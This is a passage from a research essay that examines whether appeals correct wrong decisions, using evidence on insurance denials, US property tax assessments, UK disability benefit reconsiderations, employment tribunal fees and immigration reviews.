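Firmer evidence about automation comes from internal company documents obtained for *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The insurer UnitedHealthcare denied 10.9% of requests for post-acute care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022, while it was automating parts of the process. In early 2021 it tested a model for handling authorisations and found that reviews went faster and denials rose. According to meeting minutes, denials rose because the original reviewers had missed evidence against approval. If that is right, the extra denials were correct. The report does not establish how much of the increase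 from 2020 to 2022 came from software.

They also found that in December 2022 a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to predict which denials of post-acute care would lead to appeals, and which of those appeals would succeed. The findings include no evidence that the company used such a model. An insurer that had one could correct likely errors before anyone complained. It could also, like the adjudicator in Shavell's model, reserve its denials for the patients least likely to appeal.

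## Do the people with the largest errors appeal most? Evidence from property tax

Property tax valuations are easier to check than insurance denials, which an expert usually has to review by rereading the file. Many owners eventually sell, and the sale price shows how far off the valuation was, whether or not they appealed. Researchers can therefore compare where the errors are with where the appeals come from.

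Local governments in the US tax homes at a percentage of their assessed value, an official estimate of what each home would sell for. Larger jurisdictions have too many homes to visit, so they estimate values with statistical models that use features such as floor area and location. Owners who think the estimate is too high can appeal to the assessor's office, a review board or both, depending on the place.

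The usual measure of error is the assessment ratio, the assessed value divided by the sale price. Homes that should face the same tax rate should have the same ratio, so a difference between their ratios is an error. A low ratio alone is not, because some places deliberately assess homes at a fraction of their market value. If two homes each sell for $200,000 but the county values one at $180,000 and the other at $220,000, the second owner pays 22% more tax for the same schools and roads.

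### What sale prices show

In *The Assessment Gap*, Avenancio-León and Howard (2021) matched about 7 million property assessments from 2005 to 2016 with sale prices from the same year. They excluded California, where state law tightly limits assessments. They took each seller's race and ethnicity from mortgage records and compared only homes under exactly the same local governments. Relative to sale price, Black owners' assessments were 12.7% higher than white owners', and the gap for Black and Hispanic owners together was 9.8%. These owners therefore paid roughly 10–13% more tax for the same services, an extra $300–390 a year for a typical minority homeowner.

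Sale prices could mislead if Black sellers got less than their homes were worth, because a fair valuation would then look too high. Avenancio-León and Howard checked this with homes that sold at least twice, comparing the later price with what local price trends predicted. Black sellers received about 2% more than white sellers in the same neighbourhood, so the true gap may be slightly larger than the study's estimate. Any single price is still a noisy measure, since an owner in a hurry may sell cheaply, so sale prices are much better for measuring errors across thousands of homes than for measuring the error in one.

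Just over half of the gap was between neighbourhoods. The valuations responded too little to local conditions that buyers care about, so they were too high where those conditions pushed prices down. The rest, about 6% for Black owners, was between neighbours in the same census block group, an area of 600 to 3,000 people. Most assessors don't know a homeowner's race, so Avenancio-León and Howard looked at what owners do after they receive a valuation.

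### Small gaps that multiply

The study used records of appeals to the assessor's office in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, from 2002 to 2015. Black owners' assessment ratios were 5.2% higher than those of white owners in the same block group. Yet Black owners appealed slightly less than their white neighbours, and did slightly worse when they appealed. If the people with the largest errors appealed most, Black owners would have appealed more.

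| | County average | Black owners, compared with white neighbours | Black and Hispanic owners, compared with white neighbours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Owners who appealed in a year | 14.6% | 1.1 points lower | 1.2 points lower |
| Appeals that succeeded | 67.4% | 2.2 points lower | 2.1 points lower |
| Average cut after a success | 12.0% | 0.5 points smaller | 0.3 points smaller |

Each gap is small, but their effects compound. Multiplying the county averages gives a cut of about 1.2% per owner per year, counting owners who never appealed. Lowering each average by the gap for Black owners gives about 1.0%, a seventh less.

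Avenancio-León and Howard estimate directly that one year of appeals adds 0.2 percentage points to the gap between Black and white neighbours. The median owner in Cook County stays for about 14 years. If the yearly effects add up over that time, they would total 2.8 points, which is about half of the gap between neighbours and just under a quarter of the whole national gap.

That rough estimate may be too high. Cook County revalues homes every three years, and if each revaluation started from scratch, no more than three years of reductions (0.6 points) could be in force at once. Appeals would then explain only about a tenth of the gap between neighbours. But Avenancio-León and Howard found that the same home's assessment rose faster under a Black or Hispanic owner than under a white one, as it would if reductions built up. On either estimate, most of the national gap has causes other than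 appeals. Avenancio-León and Howard calculate that a simple valuation method using public price indexes for each ZIP code could remove up to 70% of the inequality without anyone appealing.

The most direct evidence on this question is an earlier Cook County study by McMillen, summarised by Avenancio-León and Howard, which found that few appeals came from the homes with the highest ratios. In large part because of this, appeals made the tax more regressive, so that it fell more heavily on cheaper homes, even though ratios moved closer to the county's target overall.

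More recent figures show that homeowners in richer neighbourhoods appeal much more often. The Cook County Treasurer's *A Broken Property Tax Appeals System* (2025) analysed more than 2 million appeals by homeowners and businesses from 2021 to 2023. Homeowners contested 11% of valuations in neighbourhoods with a median household income below $50,000, and 46% where it was $150,000 or more. Part of this difference may arise because homeowners in poorer parts of Chicago had less reason to appeal, as the 2021 revaluation had already lowered many initial assessments there. But homeowners in mostly Black and Latino neighbourhoods also appealed less than those in mostly white neighbourhoods with similar incomes.

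A successful appeal in Cook County mostly moves tax onto other people, since local governments set the total they want to collect. The Treasurer's office estimates that appeals raised homeowners' bills by nearly 10% in the poorest group of neighbourhoods and 5% in the richest. Businesses won nearly 90% of the reductions in assessed value, so they caused much of the increase. The office also cites a 2017 *Chicago Tribune* investigation, which found that wealthier homeowners appealed more and won larger cuts, even though the assessor was more likely to have undervalued their homes. Cutting the assessed value of an undervalued home makes the error worse, but a county that counts successful appeals would record the cut as a correction.

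### Equal results in North Carolina

Durham County, North Carolina, has a similar mismatch between errors and appeals. McLaughlin reports in *Analyzing Property Tax Appeals for Systemic Bias* that the county valued its most expensive homes at 89% of their market value on average and its least expensive at 111%. Yet McLaughlin (2021) reports in *Durham County Tax Appeal Study* that owners of the most expensive homes appealed at a rate of 14.9% after the 2016 revaluation, compared with 6.9% for the cheapest homes. In 2019 the rates were 11.2% and 2.8%. The two sources may define cheap and expensive homes differently, and some expensive homes will have been overvalued despite the average.

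Appeals were also less common in neighbourhoods where most residents belonged to minorities. In 2016, the appeal rate was 3.6% in these neighbourhoods and 6.6% in majority-white ones. By 2019, the gap had narrowed because the rate in majority-white neighbourhoods had fallen to 4.6%, while the other rate was still 3.6%. Unlike in Cook County, the results of appeals showed no consistent pattern by race, income or home value. In 2016, the median reduction was 10.3% in the whitest group of neighbourhoods and 9.8% in the group with the most minority residents.

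McLaughlin finds no evidence of racial bias in the review board's decisions, reasoning that hearings take place in person and a biased board would have given minority owners worse results. That is reasonable, but equal reductions may not be fair. If the minority owners who appealed had larger errors in their assessments, as the national data suggest, fair treatment would have given them larger reductions. The study also excluded appeals that cut a home's assessed value by more than 40%, to focus on typical homes, and these probably included some of the worst errors.

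A second study, *Mecklenburg County Property Tax Appeals* (McLaughlin, 2022), separates informal requests to the tax office, made by phone or email, from formal appeals to the county's review board. The informal requests, a kind of internal review, cut valuations by an average of 5.0% in majority-white neighbourhoods and 2.7% in majority-minority ones. Formal appeals cut them by an average of 5.7% in both. The study didn't examine the content of the appeals, so it doesn't show whether the tax office treated similar requests differently or white owners sent better evidence.

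### The Indianapolis experiment

Records like these show who appeals but not why. Holz, Novgorodsky and Simon (2024), in *Racial Inequality in Property Tax Appeals*, tested several explanations in Indianapolis, where the county values homes with a formula and the state checks the results against recent sales. In April 2022 and again in April 2023, they mailed 80,000 homeowners an invitation to an online survey. They randomly assigned the 1,844 who took part to four groups, then checked county records to see who had appealed.

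The control group received only a reminder that they could appeal. A second group also learned that in 2022, 73% of appeals in the county succeeded and a successful one cut the tax bill by 22% on average. A third group also received a step-by-step guide that took owners from choosing a comparable home as evidence to having a completed form. The fourth group received all of this, and anyone in it who filed had a one in four chance of winning a guarantee that they would save at least $75. If a winner's appeal failed, the researchers would pay the full $75, and if it saved $30, they would pay the other $45.

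| Group | Black and Hispanic owners who appealed | Other owners who appealed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control | 6% | 7% |
| Information | 8% | 13% |
| Information and guide | 36% | 41% |
| Information, guide and insurance | 50% | 40% |

Before the experiment, only 40% of minority owners knew they could appeal, compared with 64% of other owners. In the control group, minority owners were 24 percentage points more likely than other owners to say they wanted to appeal, but slightly less likely to file an appeal. The difference in filing is very weak evidence, because only five of the group's 82 minority owners appealed, and one more appeal would have closed the gap. There is stronger evidence from the year before, when minority owners were 45% less likely to appeal.

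The guide had by far the largest effect. Among minority owners, it reduced the share who wanted to appeal but didn't by 28 percentage points, compared with 11 points among other owners. So for many minority owners, the obstacle came after they had decided an appeal was a good idea. But the gap in filing between minority and other owners was still about as wide with the guide as with information alone. In a later Texas trial, reported in *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI* (Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues, 2026), an AI chatbot raised filing less among disadvantaged households than among others.

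Only the insurance reversed the gap, adding 14 points to minority owners' filing rate and nothing to other owners'. Holz and colleagues think this is because minority owners expected discrimination. An owner who expects the county to reject her appeal has little reason to care about the average success rate, but the $75 doesn't depend on the county. Most participants of every race doubted that the system was free of racial discrimination. But minority owners had started out more optimistic than others about winning, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. The insurance was worth at most $18.75 on average, so it may have persuaded only people who were already close to filing.

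### Did the extra appeals succeed?

The treatments raised filing among both minority and non-minority owners, but produced a statistically significant rise in successful appeals only among non-minority owners. Holz and colleagues conclude that appeals widen the inequality they are supposed to reduce. They also found that the two groups chose similar comparable homes as evidence. If anything, minority owners chose slightly larger homes, which should have helped them.

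This is the most important result in the paper and also one of the weakest. It covers only the 983 owners in the 2022 survey, and by March 2023 the county had finished only about a third of their appeals. If minority owners made up the same share of that survey as of the whole sample, each group had about 40 minority owners. Even in the insurance group, they would have filed about 20 appeals, of which the county would have decided six or seven. With so few decisions, a real improvement could easily go unnoticed. Minority owners' appeals may also have been taking longer, though the difference in completion rates could be due to chance.

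A second experiment tested how officials treat people who ask for help. The researchers emailed 410 county assessors in several states, posing as homeowners who wanted to know how to appeal. Each assessor received six emails, with first names chosen to suggest a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman. Assessors answered 45% of the emails with white names, 44% of those with Hispanic names and 37% of those with Black names.

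Half of the emails mentioned evidence that the valuation was too high, such as a recent appraisal. This didn't narrow the gap in reply rates between Black and white owners, which Holz and colleagues take as a sign of hostility rather than of a belief that Black owners have weaker cases. The inference is weak, because the evidence made almost no difference to the overall reply rate. If assessors ignored it in everyone's emails, it couldn't have changed their view of Black owners' cases. The lower reply rate for Black owners is much better established, and it matters because so many owners in Indianapolis needed help to file, but it doesn't show how assessors decide appeals.

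Women faced some of the same problems. In the Indianapolis control group, 4.8% of women appealed, compared with 8.4% of men. Telling women the success rate and typical saving closed that gap, but the information significantly increased successful appeals only among men. Assessors also answered 40% of emails from women, compared with 44% of emails from men.

### Are appeals just less worthwhile for cheaper homes?

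Owners of cheaper homes might appeal less because they have less to gain. At a typical tax rate of 1.4%, overvaluing a $100,000 home by 10% costs its owner $140 a year, while the same percentage error on a $600,000 home costs $840. If an appeal takes $200 worth of time and fixes the error for one year, only the owner of the $600,000 home can gain by filing. Like Shavell's model, this explanation doesn't depend on discrimination or lack of knowledge.

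The amount of money at stake probably explains much of the difference in appeal rates between cheap and expensive homes. In Mecklenburg County, the share of owners who made informal appeals rose from about 4% in the cheapest tenth of homes to 14% in the most expensive tenth. The pattern was less consistent in Durham, where in 2016 owners of the cheapest homes, worth an average of $57,800, appealed more than twice as often as owners of homes worth about $144,000.

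The racial gaps are harder to explain this way. In Cook County, the gap remained between neighbours, whose homes are usually closer in value than homes across the county, although Avenancio-León and Howard didn't compare appeals between homes of equal price. In Indianapolis, minority owners expected to gain more from an appeal than other owners did. If low stakes had discouraged them from appealing, the $75 guarantee should also have had more effect on owners of cheaper homes in general. Holz and colleagues found no difference in its effect between homes above and below the median value, although they could have missed a moderate difference with their sample.

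Large landlords provide another test, because they own the same kinds of houses as families. McCanless (2025), in *Constructing Public Rent*, linked ownership records to appeals in Memphis from 2021 to 2023. Institutional landlords of single-family homes appealed 12.5% of the time, other investors 4.3% and homeowners 2.2%. These gaps could reflect differences in the homes or in the size of the errors. Xiao (2024), in *Real Estate Investors and Property Taxation*, compared homes in the same areas across the US and found that assessment ratios were 3.0–4.7% lower for investors with more than 100 properties than for owner-occupiers. Appeal records from Cook County and Florida suggest that the difference arises because these investors appeal more often and win larger reductions.

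The likely reason is that a company with hundreds of houses can learn the procedure once and spread the expense over all of them, while a family has to learn it for one home. *Keeping Up with the Blackstones*, a study of Atlanta, also attributes institutional owners' greater success in appeals to economies of scale. Two identical houses with the same error can therefore have very different chances of an appeal, depending on who owns them.

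Whether the largest errors attract the most appeals also depends on whether errors are measured in dollars or as a percentage of the home's value. At a 1.4% tax rate, overvaluing a $600,000 home by 5% costs the owner $420 a year, and overvaluing a $100,000 home by 20% costs $280. The first owner has more reason to appeal, but the second has the larger error under property tax law, which holds that everyone should pay the same share of their home's value. A county that looked for faults in its valuation model by counting appeals would tend to find the 5% error first.

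## Why do people who think a decision is wrong let it stand?

Homeowners who don't appeal an overvaluation often lose a few hundred dollars a year, but benefit claimants can lose far more. The standard rate of PIP for help with daily living is £76.70 a week, or nearly £4,000 a year, and a refused claimant can ask for a mandatory reconsideration by phone for free. Even a claimant who puts her chances at 15% has an expected gain of about £600 in the first year, enough to justify many hours on hold. If claimants weighed only money and time, almost all who thought a refusal was wrong would ask for a review, but some don't.

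Most of the evidence on why people don't challenge decisions they think are wrong concerns decisions that officials made without automation. These include PIP decisions, which are based on a health professional's assessment of the claimant.

### Three kinds of cost

The public administration scholars Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan sort the burdens of dealing with government into three kinds in their book *Administrative Burden* (2018). Learning costs are the effort of finding out what a programme offers, whether one qualifies and what to do. Compliance costs are the work of filling in forms and providing documents, along with travel, waiting and fees. Psychological costs include stress, stigma and a sense of having no control.

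All three kinds of cost apply to appeals. Learning costs come early, when a person has to understand the decision, see that it may be wrong and discover that she can challenge it. Compliance costs come when she files and gathers evidence. Psychological costs can stop her at any stage, from opening the letter to facing the reviewer. Compliance and psychological costs together make up the filing friction of an appeal, meaning the time, effort, money and stress involved in making it.

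DWP's *PIP Mandatory Reconsiderations* (2026) reports interviews with 37 claimants, of whom 17 had asked for a review and 20 had not. Thirteen of those 20 had received no award, and the other seven had received less than the maximum.

Some people who didn't dispute their decision could not remember the decision letter saying they could, although it does explain how. Others understood the letter only after reading it several times or going through it with a friend or a charity. Claimants with limited English relied on translation apps and relatives. Many claimants had also assumed the DWP would contact their doctors, so they didn't know their file was missing medical evidence.

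Asking for a review then took effort. Claimants had a month to ask, by phone or post, and there was no online form. One spent about an hour and 45 minutes on hold. Another had to go into work while ill to print the form. One who never asked was still waiting to see a specialist and had nothing new to send. But many of the people who described these obstacles had filed anyway, so their accounts are better evidence of how hard it was to request a review than of what stops people from requesting one.

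Exhaustion and pessimism are better explanations. Some claimants had found the application draining and expected a challenge to be worse. "If you challenge something, it's a fight," said one who had scored zero points and didn't ask for a review. Others thought the DWP wouldn't change its mind. This belief can also weaken the challenges people do make. One claimant requested a review but sent no new evidence, because the refusal letter said the DWP had already been through all the medical letters.

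Most of the people who did ask felt that their points didn't reflect their daily lives, especially if they had scored zero. Many had been confident that they qualified. Friends or a charity had encouraged some of them, and some had been through a bad assessment, including one person whose interpreter was cut off after 20 minutes.

None of this shows how common each reason is. The researchers deliberately recruited both people who had asked for a review and people who hadn't, so 17 out of 37 is not an appeal rate. They report that "some" or "many" claimants gave a reason, without counts. People who distrust the DWP the most may also have been the least willing to talk to researchers working on its behalf. Because the researchers didn't find out how the reviews ended, we can't tell whether the people who gave up had better or worse cases than those who carried on.

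### Few requests even when asking is easy

If the burden of filing an appeal were the main obstacle, a very simple procedure should attract many requests. English homelessness law provides a partial test. When a council refuses an applicant housing, she has 21 days to ask for an internal review. She needs no legal argument, and a more senior officer must decide the case from scratch.

Cowan and Halliday (2003), in *The appeal of internal review*, asked why most applicants did not challenge refusals even though they still needed help. The fieldwork took about a year at each of two sites, between June 2000 and September 2001. Researchers watched officers make decisions, then interviewed refused applicants and people who were unhappy with the home they had been offered. Cowan, Dymond and colleagues (2017), in *Reconsidering Mandatory Reconsideration*, name "applicant fatigue" as one of several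 reasons that emerged.

They also surveyed councils five times between 1998 and 2014. In the first half of 2014, 61% of the 139 councils that answered the question had received five or fewer review requests. Councils rejected 57,520 applications over the whole year, which is about 90 per council in six months if spread evenly over the 300 or so councils in the survey. Big cities rejected more than that, so a typical council rejected fewer.

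Cowan and colleagues conclude that only a tiny proportion of aggrieved applicants ask for a review. The surveys can't quite establish this, because they didn't measure how many of the rejected applicants were aggrieved. Some may have agreed with the council or found somewhere else to live. But if fatigue is a common reason for not appealing, appeals will miss more of the errors in the longest and most complicated applications. Those applicants will have the least energy left to appeal, and a complicated application gives an official more chances to make a mistake.

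### Fear and gratitude

An appeal can also seem to risk something a person already has. A PIP claimant with a partial award has reason to worry, because the DWP looks at the whole case again. The DWP's interviewers didn't report this fear, but it was prominent in a study of people with less secure positions.

Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, interviewed applicants, officials and helpers about land deeds near Chennai, India, and subsidised housing around Boston. Neither system used algorithms, but governments are developing software for similar decisions, so the researchers chose these systems to learn what already stops people from contesting.

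In Boston, a woman who had immigrated from El Salvador was refused priority for housing. She appealed with a case manager's help and won. She told the researchers that she still didn't understand why the housing authority had turned her down, and that she wouldn't appeal again because she was grateful to be allowed to live in the US and didn't want to bother anybody. Her case doesn't fit well with the idea that people mainly need better explanations, because she appealed without understanding the decision and gave other reasons for not appealing again.

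Near Chennai, many women from the Irula, an Indigenous community, were afraid to approach officials alone. Residents of one village said a local leader had moved them down the list for housing because they hadn't supported him in an election. They were still willing to contest decisions as a group, through joint letters and meetings that workers from a local organisation attended with them. An agency that counted only individual appeals would miss most of these challenges.

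Language barriers and missed letters were also problems in Boston. Applicants generally had ten days to reply to the housing authority, and staff wondered whether some applicants ever received its warnings. One employee sent a machine-translated letter if she happened to know that the applicant didn't speak English.

Karusala and colleagues argue that helpers such as case managers and lawyers make contesting a decision possible. They probably overstate this, because they found many of the applicants in their study through those same helpers. People who had no help, and who may be the most likely to stay silent, are largely missing from the study.

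### How much does confidence matter?

Surveys can reach people who have had no contact with a lawyer or charity. *Justice & the Capability to Function in Society* (Pleasence and Balmer, 2019) reports that 10–20% of people with a legal problem typically do nothing about it, and that the figure was 44% in one national survey. The reasons they give include a lack of knowledge, time, money or confidence. These surveys cover all kinds of legal problem, including disputes with neighbours and shops, so the figures are not estimates of how many people leave an official decision unchallenged.

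A survey in England and Wales measured confidence by asking people to imagine having various legal problems and to say how likely they were to reach a solution. Pleasence and Balmer (2026), in *Legal capability and access to civil justice*, report a statistically significant fall in inaction as confidence rose. They don't give the size of the fall, which could be small, so this result doesn't show how much inaction comes from low confidence.

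The second measure is the General Legal Confidence scale, which Pleasence and Balmer (2019) introduced in *Development of a General Legal Confidence Scale*. It describes a legal dispute that becomes steadily more difficult and asks people how confident they are of getting a fair outcome they would be happy with. A survey of 6,008 people in the Australian state of Victoria used this scale and tests of knowledge and skill. Victoria Law Foundation's *A new perspective* reports that confidence and practical skills, such as filling in forms and writing letters, were linked to how people dealt with their problems, but knowing the law made little difference. Helping refused claimants write a letter might therefore do more for them than giving them a leaflet about entitlements.

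Confidence depends partly on how earlier problems turned out. People who thought they had received a fair outcome scored higher, and in England and Wales those who had done nothing about a problem scored lower. Pleasence and Balmer also describe Rebecca Sandefur's study of low- and moderate-income residents of a Midwestern US city. People there developed what she called "frustrated resignation" after repeatedly failing to resolve their problems, and inaction spread through the community. If the same happens with appeals, people in a neighbourhood where an agency has wrongly rejected appeals for years will file fewer of them, and the agency's decisions there will look better in its figures.

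Disadvantaged groups are sometimes more confident than others, however. In Victoria, after the researchers adjusted for other characteristics, people with higher incomes tended to be less confident, while Indigenous people and those who didn't speak English at home were more confident. That fits the Indianapolis trial, in which minority homeowners started out more optimistic about winning than others.

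Distrust may matter more than low skills or confidence. In Victoria, the links between low skills or confidence and unmet legal need largely disappeared after the researchers accounted for problem type and demographics, but most of the links with negative attitudes to law and lawyers remained. People with negative attitudes were more likely to do nothing, but also more likely to get independent help.

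### Do the same reasons apply to software?

Automation could make some of these obstacles larger and others smaller. If software has matched a claimant to someone else's wages, the decision letter may not mention the match, which makes the mistake harder to spot than an official's misjudgement. But someone afraid of offending an official may find it easier to say that a computer got something wrong.

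Karusala and colleagues cite studies from India suggesting that people may defer to software too. In those studies, vulnerable people facing AI decisions about loans, jobs and medical diagnoses expressed respect for the technology's authority and a sense of obligation more than suspicion or a feeling of injustice.

Two recent projects deal directly with automated decisions, but neither observed people deciding whether to appeal a real one. In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (October 2025), Yurrita, Verma and colleagues asked 21 people with experience of renting out their homes what information and procedures people would need to contest a system that detects illegal holiday rentals. People discussing an imaginary accusation haven't just spent months on an application, so a study like this is likely to miss exhaustion as a reason for not appealing.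 In *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop* (2026), Schmude, Pahr and colleagues designed an interface that helps social counsellors understand and challenge a system for detecting welfare fraud. It could help people who go to a counsellor, but many of those who let a decision stand never do.

### Acceptance and anger

Some people don't appeal because they accept the decision. Many of the PIP claimants with an award thought their scores were fair, and some applicants had never expected to qualify. Appeals are supposed to work this way, and the audit of American insurers suggested that they sometimes do.

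A claimant who never expected to qualify may have misunderstood the rules, and will then accept a wrong refusal as readily as a correct one. Even when a problem appears serious, many people take no action, according to *New Vision for a New Future* (2025), a pilot survey by the Victorian Legal Services Board and Commissioner.

Anger, by contrast, leads some people to appeal without really trying to change the outcome. A few PIP claimants used the review to complain about how the DWP had treated them. One, who hadn't known they could make a complaint, wrote a letter to vent and was prepared to accept the same decision again. Such people may still have been wrongly refused, since a bad assessment can both anger a claimant and produce a wrong decision. But several claimants who asked for a review said they had reacted badly to the blunt tone of the decision letter, so an agency could reduce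 appeals by writing more politely, without correcting any decisions.

To tell whether people accept a decision or are discouraged from appealing it, an agency would have to check unappealed decisions and also interview the people who received them. Suppose it draws 100 unappealed refusals at random and asks each person, before revealing the result of the check, whether the refusal was right. Sixty say yes and 40 say no. The check finds that 6 of the 60 refusals and 12 of the 40 were wrong. In this invented example, interviews alone would not show that a third of the errors affected people who thought their refusal was right, or that 28 of the 40 people who disagreed had been rightly refused.

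An experiment could show what stops people who disagree with a decision from challenging it. Some PIP claimants suggested enclosing the review form with the decision letter, and the DWP could do this for a random half of refusals. If most claimants who don't request a review have accepted a correct decision, the form should produce few extra requests, and most of those should fail. If it produces many, and they succeed about as often as requests usually do, then errors had been going uncorrected because claimants had to find and print the form themselves.

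The DWP could test the effect of anger by telling another random group, in the same letter, how to make a complaint. Some people who only wanted to complain would then stop asking for reviews. If the overturn rate among the remaining requests went up, that would mean the angry requests had been weaker than average. If it stayed the same, that would mean the angry claimants had been right about as often as everyone else.

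## Do fees, deadlines and compulsory reviews remove weak cases or strong ones?

Institutions often make appealing harder on purpose by charging a fee, shortening the deadline or requiring an internal review first. They usually say this will discourage weak cases, and Shavell argues for fees on the same grounds. If a barrier works this way, a larger share of appeals should succeed after it is introduced.

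Suppose that 1,000 people appeal, 400 of them were wronged, and reviewers get every case right. The institution then introduces a barrier.

| Effect of the barrier | Strong cases left | Weak cases left | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No barrier | 400 | 600 | 40% |
| Stops half of the weak cases | 400 | 300 | 57% |
| Stops half of the strong cases and three-quarters of the weak | 200 | 150 | 57% |
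| Stops three-quarters of the strong cases and half of the weak | 100 | 300 | 25% |

The success rate rises to 57% whether the barrier stops no strong cases or 200 of them. A higher rate means only that the barrier stopped a larger share of weak cases than of strong ones. To find out how many strong cases it stopped, we also need the number of successes.

Both figures can change for other reasons. An opponent who expects a claimant to give up rather than pay a fee has less reason to settle, so strong cases that used to settle may go to a hearing and raise the success rate. People with lawyers may also be more likely to get past a barrier, and the remaining cases could then win more often because lawyers present them better. The barriers below all apply to decisions that people made, but each could be applied to automated decisions too.

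### Mandatory reconsideration

Until the UK introduced mandatory reconsideration in 2013, people who were refused a benefit could appeal directly to a tribunal. *'Mandatory Reconsideration' in 2024*, a briefing by the UK charity Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG, 2024), says the new stage dramatically cut the number of cases reaching the tribunal. Ministry of Justice figures show benefit appeals falling from about 500,000 in 2012–13 to just over 110,000 in 2014–15. Over the next few years, the share of hearings that claimants won rose from roughly 40% to about 60%.

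The higher success rate suggests that reconsideration removed mostly weak cases. But even if all 110,000 appeals had gone to a hearing, a 60% success rate would have produced only 66,000 wins, compared with 200,000 at the old rate and volume. Some of the missing wins were cases that the DWP now corrected at reconsideration. Others never arose because the department paused repeat assessments for Employment and Support Allowance, another large benefit, in 2014. The mix of benefits was also changing, since PIP only began in 2013. It's therefore hard to say how much of the rise in the success rate or the fall in wins came from mandatory reconsideration.

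The DWP's statistics to April 2026 follow PIP decisions made between January 2021 and December 2025 through each later stage. They separate initial decisions from award reviews, in which the department looks again at what an existing claimant receives.

| | Initial decisions | Award reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decisions after an assessment | 3.6 million | 2.6 million |
| Reconsiderations requested, as a share of decisions | 20% | 12% |
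| Completed reconsiderations that changed the award | 16% | 28% |
| Completed reconsiderations that led to an appeal | 34% | 37% |
| Appeals the DWP conceded before a hearing | 19% | 45% |
| Hearings that claimants won | 65% | 80% |
| All decisions overturned at a hearing | 3% | 1% |

The best argument for keeping the stage is the number of decisions it corrects. For initial decisions, reconsideration changed roughly 100,000 awards, about as many as tribunals did, and spared those claimants a hearing. It is also fairly quick, taking about six weeks in April 2026. It can find more errors when staff seek more evidence. The DWP began contacting claimants to ask for it in 2019, and the share of reconsiderations that changed an award rose from 23% in January to 39% in December.

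When the DWP reconsidered initial decisions, it left 84% unchanged, and claimants who then went to a hearing usually won. In award reviews, the department conceded 45% of appeals, nearly all of them against decisions it had recently reconsidered. New evidence may explain many of those concessions. Even so, claimants who stopped after reconsideration lost the chance that the department would concede on appeal.

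Many claimants stop after reconsideration. *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making*, a report by the UK law reform charity JUSTICE, counted 780,000 PIP awards that reconsideration left unchanged between April 2013 and September 2020. Of those claimants, 360,000 (46%) appealed. Because 67% of the appeals that reached a hearing succeeded, JUSTICE infers that there are more wrong decisions among the 420,000 people who didn't appeal.

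That is very likely true, but the number is very uncertain. About 280,000 people missed out if those decisions were wrong as often as the ones tribunals heard, but 42,000 did if one in ten was wrong. The current 34% is a share of all completed reconsiderations, including those that changed the award, so it isn't evidence that appeals have become rarer since JUSTICE's count.

CPAG describes some claimants of Attendance Allowance, a disability benefit for people over state pension age, who had strong cases but nearly dropped out. In guidance from April 2023, DWP told staff to respond to a request for reconsideration by phoning the claimant to explain the original decision. If the claimant accepted the explanation, DWP closed the matter, normally without sending anything in writing or mentioning the right to appeal.

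One claimant told the caller that he saw no point in continuing. Another was confused by the call, and the department treated her request as withdrawn. Advisers from RNIB, a sight loss charity, pursued both cases, and both claimants received the benefit on appeal. CPAG chose these examples to criticise the policy, so we can't use them to estimate how common such cases are. But they show that a call can stop people who would have won. Without an adviser, neither case would have appeared in the appeal figures.

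### Adding and removing a stage in the United States

The US Social Security Administration has run disability appeals both with and without a compulsory review. People refused benefits normally have to ask for a reconsideration by a different examiner before they can see a judge. In 1999 the agency dropped this stage in ten states, including New York, Pennsylvania and part of California, and it restored the stage between 2019 and 2020.

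This makes a better test than the UK's change, because the other states kept the stage throughout. If reconsideration mostly discourages people with weak cases, dropping it should bring more people before judges and lower the share who win, but hardly change the number who get benefits in the end. If it discourages people with strong cases, that number should rise. A study would need to follow people from their first refusal, since judges' records leave out everyone who gave up earlier. It would also need to account for another experiment in the same states, which let examiners decide many claims without a medical consultant's approval.

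### Employment tribunal fees

A fee is easier to study than a review stage, because a fee doesn't correct any decisions. From July 2013, workers in Great Britain had to pay to bring a claim against an employer. Taking a claim to a hearing cost £390 for simple claims, such as unpaid wages, and £1,200 for most others, including unfair dismissal and discrimination. People with low incomes and few savings could apply to pay less or nothing. One of the government's aims was to deter weak claims.

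The trade union UNISON challenged the fees, and the UK Supreme Court examined their effects in *R (UNISON) v Lord Chancellor* (2017). Claims had fallen by 66–70% over the long term. A consistently smaller share succeeded than before the fees, and a larger share failed, which was the opposite of what the government had hoped for.

The success rate doesn't support the idea that the fees filtered out weak claims, but it doesn't prove that they stopped more strong claims than weak ones either. The rate is hard to interpret because employers could wait to see whether a worker would pay the hearing fee before making an offer, which would change which cases settled. From May 2014, workers also had to contact Acas, the public conciliation service, before making a claim, which complicates the rate further.

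The judgment also noted that small claims had fallen more than large ones, as Shavell's model would predict. A worker with a 50% chance of winning £300 would lose £45 on average by paying £390 to reach a hearing, even if the employer always repaid the fee when she won. A worker with an equally strong claim for £10,000 would still have good reason to pay.

The Supreme Court ruled that the fees were unlawful from the start. Its main reason was that people have a constitutional right of access to the courts, and a fee is unlawful if it creates a real risk of preventing them from using that right. The judges didn't require proof that a particular worker had been unable to pay. They relied on the large, lasting fall in claims, and on worked examples of low-income households that would have had to give up ordinary spending to afford the fees. They added that a fee can also block access by making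 it irrational to pursue a small claim.

The court rejected the government's view of tribunals as largely a service to their users, because employers are more likely to respect workers' rights when they know workers can enforce them. Shavell's model of adjudicators relies on the same kind of threat. A fee weakens that threat for everyone, including workers who never have a dispute.

### Replacing appeals with reviews

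The UK government has also removed independent appeals for some decisions. Under the Immigration Act 2014, many people refused permission to work or study in the UK lost the right to appeal to a tribunal. They got an administrative review instead, in which another Home Office official checks the refusal for mistakes. Ministers argued that tribunals were often correcting simple casework errors, which officials could fix faster and more cheaply.

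Before the change, about half of appeals in the main categories succeeded. When the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration examined the new system in 2016, fewer than one in ten reviews requested inside the UK led to a different decision.

A change in who complained is unlikely to explain a drop that large. The review was cheaper and simpler than an appeal, so it may have attracted some weaker cases, but officials had also replaced tribunals and worked under different rules. They mostly couldn't consider new evidence, while tribunals had often heard some, along with human rights arguments. If a missing document would have reversed a refusal, the Home Office's figures would still show the refusal as checked and upheld.

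### Ten days to appeal a removal order

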